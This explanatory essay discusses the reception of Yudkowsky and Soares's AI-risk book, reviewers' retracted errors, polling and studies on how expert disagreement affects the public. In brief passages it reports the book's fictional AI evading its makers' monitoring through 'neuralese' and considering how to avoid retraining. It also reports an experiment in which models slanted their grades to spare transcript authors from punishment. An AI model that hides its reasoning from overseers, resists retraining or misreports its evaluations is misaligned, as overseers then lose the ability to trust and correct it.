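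One commenter replied that the easier measures are not wins because they were unlikely to bring the risk of takeover below 50%, and doubted that anyone who thinks stopping AI is a dumb idea takes takeover seriously. A reviewer whom Mowshowitz discusses sided with MacAskill, comparing Yudkowsky and Soares to a watchman who fears dragons but rejects every easy defence. Mowshowitz said the merit of this criticism depends on whether those defences stop dragons. He thinks lesser measures can help and that people who agree should propose them.

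Mowshowitz is also not concerned that the field will be judged by its most extreme view. He argues that opponents always do this, and invent an extremist if they cannot find one, so the damage is already "priced in". That may be true of hostile lobbyists, but MacAskill's donor was a worried person with a lot of money who thought the field had only one idea.

The story is a single recollection, and MacAskill was guessing at the cause. The TIME article appeared in 2023, so the book had nothing to do with it. It is also unclear whether criticism of Yudkowsky would have helped. The donor already thought stopping AI was a bad idea, and a review saying so would have confirmed that view. The donor lacked an account of the other work people in the field do and want to fund. An allied critic can supply one only by devoting part of the review to their own proposals, and MacAskill's review left out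 his support for compute monitoring.

### Errors that came to light

The case for open criticism is easiest to check where someone changed their mind. Collier did so in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* by Max Harms, who had welcomed "nerds from across the internet" picking the book apart. She explained that her drafts had tried to distinguish an intelligence explosion from fast takeoff and other kinds of sudden change, but that she had published the most extreme formulation, which she now agreed was inaccurate. She still objected that the book needs some radical discontinuity. She also said she would have accepted a title claiming "an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". Many readers had misunderstood her position, and she thought she had probably made a rhetorical mistake by saying so little about her own beliefs.

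Collier wrote that Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. Another commenter quoted the passage in which Sable's makers build this in from the start, and pointed out that earlier models in the story had already thought about how to avoid retraining. A third accepted the correction but defended her broader point, arguing that Sable does invent a new way of thinking overnight, that its makers' monitoring tools fail as a result, and that a more continuous story might not have had such a jump. By the end of the exchange, Collier was less sure what the book was arguing and how she might have misread it.

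Greenblatt also withdrew his claim that the book's online supplement never mentions the argument that an AI might spare people as part of a trade, after Soares pointed him to the places where it does. He still thought the relevant footnote did not engage seriously with the argument.

In another thread, Greenblatt had given an example of how different the world might be before superintelligence, in which a million AIs had each spent a hundred years on alignment. A commenter doubted that anyone could get so much work out of AIs without first slowing down. Greenblatt admitted that he had not analysed the question properly, and said he expected to end up thinking the risk was higher. He then wrote out a rough estimate in which a hundred thousand AIs working for twenty years were enough. The commenter pointed out that this was a fiftieth of the work in the original example. Greenblatt said the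 difference was within his margin of error and that his numbers were not very good.

The Changing Lanes reviewer reposted his review in 2026 with a note giving evidence against his own main objection. In an Anthropic experiment, AI models graded transcripts. When the models believed that a negative grade would lead to punishment for a transcript's author, they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When they graded the same transcripts with no memory of the earlier task, and believed that a *positive* grade would lead to punishment, they gave positive grades 3% of the time. The models seemed to choose grades based on the consequences they expected. The reviewer wrote that this was not yet a goal but "a gesture toward one", and that he was updating accordingly. He did not change his mind about the prose. The correction came from an experiment rather than another reader, but it was possible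 only because he had published a specific claim.

In all these cases the critics moved towards Yudkowsky and Soares's position, so at least some of the criticism eventually helped the book's case. But the corrections reached few people. Someone who read Collier's review in Asterisk would have to find a comment on a different website to learn that she had withdrawn part of it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has largely given up on LessWrong as a place where argument improves beliefs. He first blamed sensationalism, which in his experience was what changed minds there. Later in the same discussion he decided a bigger problem was that people rarely notice mistakes in arguments for their own side, and easily repair the ones they do notice, while a mistake on the other side looks like a gaping hole. His example was Collier's review. When he spotted its error about the intelligence explosion,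 he immediately replaced it with a claim he does hold, that nobody should be confident of doom without a very fast takeoff. He expected people sympathetic to MIRI to stop at the error. Shlegeris was less pessimistic. He thought his and his colleagues' comments had improved how thoughtful LessWrong readers think about AI risk, though he admitted he was arguing there partly to put off writing a piece for computer security experts at AI companies.

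### Who was supposed to build the coalition

Some critics objected that they alone were being asked to compromise. When the LessWrong post on the Shanghai Communiqué urged people to build on areas of agreement, one commenter answered that this was a good reason to choose a different title from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares had centred their book on a claim that many potential allies reject, and now other people were telling those allies to focus on common ground. Shlegeris made a related point to Bensinger. He thought the weaker claims, which he and MacAskill accept, were the ones that mattered for decisions, but the book had emphasized a stronger one, so a reviewer could reasonably respond to that. Bensinger agreed that this was reasonable, but he still wanted reviewers to give the shared claims much more space, especially when writing for a hundred thousand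 people on Twitter.

The commenter soon withdrew part of the objection because what people say unprompted differs from what they say in response to someone else. Soares made a similar distinction in his answer. He said he had been describing the situation as he saw it, whereas people who comment on another person's work should start with the most important points, which for most audiences will be points of agreement. He acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky would have written a very different book if they had tried to speak for all effective altruists and rationalists. He said that having had no part in the drafting and disagreeing with the specifics was "a fine reason" not to rally behind it.

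The commenter accepted that this was a reasonable strategy for someone with Soares's beliefs, but thought that building a coalition would have been reasonable too. The commenter still resented the social pressure on people who disagreed, from others who did not acknowledge that the request was one-sided. Arnold, though enthusiastic about the book, also thought it wrong to scold people for not cooperating, because Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately not written something the whole community could support. His narrower complaint was that some people distanced themselves rather ostentatiously. Another participant thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had missed their opportunity, that LessWrong was now missing its own, and that each side naturally blamed the other more.

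### An argument or a campaign

One commenter on Arnold's post suggested that the debate was going in circles because the book is both a set of arguments and an attempt to change how the world talks about AI, and people were judging it as one or the other.

Readers who judge the book as an argument expect it to answer the strongest objections, and they think finding holes is how people reach the truth. When defenders reply that a popular book deserves a lower standard, or that critics should be slower to object, these readers decide that the defenders have stopped thinking and are just supporting their side. Others judge the book as a campaign and think it already does a lot to satisfy fussy specialists who were never its main audience. When people who want governments to act publish objections that will reassure the public, this second group decides that the critics either don't care what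 happens or are naive enough to hurt their own side.

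## What is known about the effects of the book and of open disagreement

Those who complain about the reviews expect them to reassure the public, while the critics expect an overconfident book to make the public stop listening to the field. Nobody seems to have published a study of how the reviews affected their readers. The evidence is indirect and comes from the book's reach, opinion polls, a small survey at a talk about the book, and experiments on other subjects, mainly climate change.

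### The book's reach

The book reached seventh on the New York Times bestseller list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth on the hardcover nonfiction list, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A commenter on the post wondered what the ranking meant, since the book had few Amazon reviews at the time. No sales figure seems to be public. The New Yorker and the Guardian included the book in their lists of the best books of 2025.

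MIRI gave its own assessment of the book's effect in late 2025, during its first fundraiser in six years. It thought it was too early to judge with confidence but saw promising signs. Millions of people had watched interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares, and the book's endorsers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. Several members of Congress, whom MIRI did not name, had told it that the book influenced their thinking. MIRI admitted that nobody yet knew how much action would follow. It was asking for $6 million, partly to hire someone to measure which messages work, so it was presumably still relying on impressions.

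Shlegeris, who had been happy to recommend the book, later wrote that it had not changed public perception of AI risk much compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. This affected whether he thought promoting it was worthwhile, because he had always seen large downsides in Yudkowsky becoming more influential within AI safety but had thought that enough public attention might outweigh them. He said he was not confident about this, and that he mentioned it publicly only because Yudkowsky's behaviour had recently angered him. A MIRI employee agreed that *AI 2027* had had a more visible impact so far, but was more optimistic about the book's future and was watching its continuing sales and its use in university courses. Neither gave any figures.

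### Opinion before and after September 2025

The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 39% in a 2024 poll (YouGov, 2024) and 36% at the end of that year, as reported in MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). Concern was already growing before the book came out, though it had not returned to its April 2023 level.

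In YouGov's later figures, from *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The book doesn't obviously explain a change on only one side of politics, since both Bannon and Goldberg endorsed it.

Two other poll questions, neither of which mentions extinction, show less movement, or movement that is hard to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of people who say the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has stayed close to that since, at 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the year that included the book's release, but it had been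 40% in 2023.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The difference between this total of 73% and YouGov's 43% does not show that concern rose by 30 points. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a much weaker possibility than AI that will end the human race. Quinnipiac also telephones random numbers, whereas YouGov draws on people who signed up to answer surveys, and it polled soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five American surveys and warns that small changes in wording can shift the answers substantially, although more people were negative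 than positive in all five.

The same poll gives the allied critics some support on policy. A year after the book came out, its main fear was widespread, but more Americans wanted American AI companies to slow down (47%) than to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety (30%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Americans were also more concerned about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%).

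None of these trends can isolate the book's effect, because too much else happened in AI in the same year. Even in a quiet year, the effect would be hard to detect. The United States has about 270 million adults. If 500,000 of them had read the book and all had gone from unconcerned to concerned, the national figure would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 4 points in YouGov's June 2025 survey. Interviews reached far more people, but if ten million adults had watched one and a tenth of them had changed their minds, the figure would have risen by only about 0.4 points.

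The numbers for the reviews are even smaller. MacAskill's review had more than 100,000 views. If each view had come from a different American adult who then stopped worrying about AI, national concern would have fallen by 0.04 percentage points. Any effect that matters would have to come through a few influential readers, such as officials, donors and employees of AI companies, and a national poll would barely measure their views.

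### What opponents did with the disagreement

Tyler Cowen linked to the reviews, so at least one prominent sceptic found them useful. On the EA Forum, a commenter responded to MIRI's fundraiser by quoting Collier's review at length, especially her complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares do not update their views. The commenter argued that MIRI deserved close scrutiny because it was asking people to divert money from the world's poorest people, farm animals or other AI safety groups. A MIRI employee replied that Collier had got basic facts about the book wrong. The commenter also had many other complaints about Yudkowsky, including one about his past views on neural networks that relied on memories the commenter later called unreliable. Given these other complaints, it is impossible to say whether the review cost MIRI any donations.

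In November 2025, Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, published an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It opened by observing that the AI safety community has no single unifying text, then treated Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one and argued against it. The observation would have been just as true without Collier's and MacAskill's reviews. The choice of target fits the critics' worry that outsiders will treat the book as the whole field's position.

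### Hearing the case for danger together with objections

Two small studies looked at what happens when people hear arguments for AI risk along with counterarguments, and they point in opposite directions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on the book in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and from the AI safety community. One objection was that AI models trained on human writing may be easier to align. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on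 largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine of them raised their estimate, six lowered it, and the rest kept it the same. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

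So people can hear serious objections and still leave more worried, which is mild evidence against the idea that any public disagreement cancels the warning. But Soares was there to answer each objection, which doesn't happen when someone reads a critical review. No comparison audience heard Soares without the objections, so the objections may have kept worry from rising further. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

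The other study, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, polled the American public in four rounds. Its organisers call it "small and scrappy". When they added counterarguments to the arguments for AI risk, the direction of the effect reversed. A commenter on the post suggested following each counterargument with a response. That is close to what happened at Harvard, and it may explain why the results differed, though the two audiences also had little in common.

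The poll comes closest to directly supporting the complaint about the reviews. However, neither study tested criticism from someone who first says that they are worried too, which is what Aella asked for. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing half of a group MacAskill's review as he posted it, and the other half a version with one added sentence endorsing the option to slow AI down. They could then ask everyone what they think MacAskill believes and how worried they are themselves.

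### Disagreement among climate scientists

Researchers have studied the effect of expert disagreement much more thoroughly for climate change. Most people cannot check the science for themselves, so they treat agreement among scientists as a sign of how strong the evidence is (Rode et al., 2021). In what psychologists call the gateway belief model, someone who thinks scientists agree becomes surer that climate change is real, then more worried about it, and then more willing to support policies against it.

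Much of the early evidence was correlational. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, found that Americans' support for climate policy was related to how much they thought scientists agreed. They also noted that organised opponents of climate legislation had tried to spread the belief that scientists disagree. McCright and co-authors (2013) broadly confirmed the relationship with a nationally representative survey from March 2012, but found that political orientation also influences how much agreement people perceive. Disliking climate policy may lead people to believe that scientists are divided.

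An experiment can avoid this problem because the researchers decide what each person reads. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, presented people with different levels of scientific certainty. Even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy. If this carries over to AI, an allied critic can do harm simply by showing that experts disagree, even if no one is persuaded by the particular objection.

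A later and much larger experiment gives a reason to expect a small effect. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people that nearly all climate scientists agree. Among more than 10,000 participants, this corrected misperceptions of the consensus by almost half a standard deviation. It made people only slightly more likely to believe in climate change, and it did not directly increase their support for public action. However, the experiment did not test the effect of showing people that experts disagree, as a critical review would. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* notes that fewer studies have looked at messages that make people think experts agree less than they do.

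A more important difference from climate change is that AI researchers are divided. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing climate change, so a person who thinks they are divided is wrong. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered nearly the same question as the Harvard audience. Their median estimate was 5% and their average was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers than the rest. A reader who learns from Collier or MacAskill that experts disagree has learned something true, and would be mistaken only in concluding that they disagree about whether there is any danger worth acting on.

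Disagreement about AI may not reassure people. The MIRI employee on the EA Forum argued that ordinary people tend to feel alarmed when one expert says an invention will kill everyone and another says it probably won't because someone will work out how to control it in time. Doubt favours carrying on as before in climate politics, but it might favour waiting when companies have not yet built the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) suggests a middle position, that discord among AI experts contributes to the conflicted attitudes seen in public surveys, but it offers no experiment to separate the effect of that discord from the effect of everything else people hear about AI.

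Experts who disagree about the odds can also issue a warning together. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 5% or 95% could all sign it. In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with the statement.

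### Stated uncertainty and trust

Greenblatt and Nanda thought the book should have been less certain. Stating uncertainty only slightly lowered people's trust in numbers and their source in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020), which is some evidence against the possible reply that the public hears any caveat as weakness. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of them run on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than as a numerical range.

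These experiments partly support the critics. They suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares could have admitted more doubt without losing much trust, and that a worried reviewer does better to write "between 1% and 10%" than "experts are unsure". But the participants read about topics such as unemployment and migration, where a wide range does not change what anyone must do right away. The experiments also do not show that overconfidence destroys trust, and Greenblatt's argument depends on that claim.

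The exact odds of extinction may not matter much to most of the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper, reports message tests with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and the risks to jobs and children were the strongest. That is a problem for the book as a campaign, however it was reviewed. It matters less for the book's attempt to reach officials, who can act without a mass movement.

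The industry's optimism was not well received either. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, compared a script in favour of AI safety with a techno-optimistic one, and respondents did not believe many of the optimistic script's claims about improving health. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. This is somewhat encouraging for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international halt, although supporting an agreement is very different from supporting their terms.

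### The radical flank effect

Someone who rejects the global halt might still welcome a book that demands it, because an extreme demand can make a milder one look reasonable. But an extreme demand can also discredit everyone associated with it. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's most radical members on support for its moderates the radical flank effect. MacAskill's potential donor, who equated AI safety with stopping AI, would be an example of the harmful kind.

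*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate movement. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical one, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from a radical agenda. Yudkowsky and Soares have a radical agenda but pursue it by writing a book and talking to politicians, so these experiments give little reason to expect that the two men make MacAskill's proposals look more moderate.

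A LessWrong discussion of the book covered several conditions that might make a radical flank helpful, including low polarization, existing momentum behind the cause, and a clear difference between moderates and radicals. One participant thought these conditions roughly cancelled out for AI, and doubted that a theory drawn from mass movements fits AI safety moderates, who mostly try to persuade a few powerful people.

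The condition that moderates and radicals differ clearly matters most for the reviews. Moderates can benefit from a more radical group only if the audience can tell the two apart, and an allied critic who explains where they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares makes that easier. Any benefit would go to the critic's own proposals, such as compute monitoring, so the critic would have to name them. It would not increase support for a halt, so someone who thinks only a halt can prevent extinction would have no reason to welcome it.
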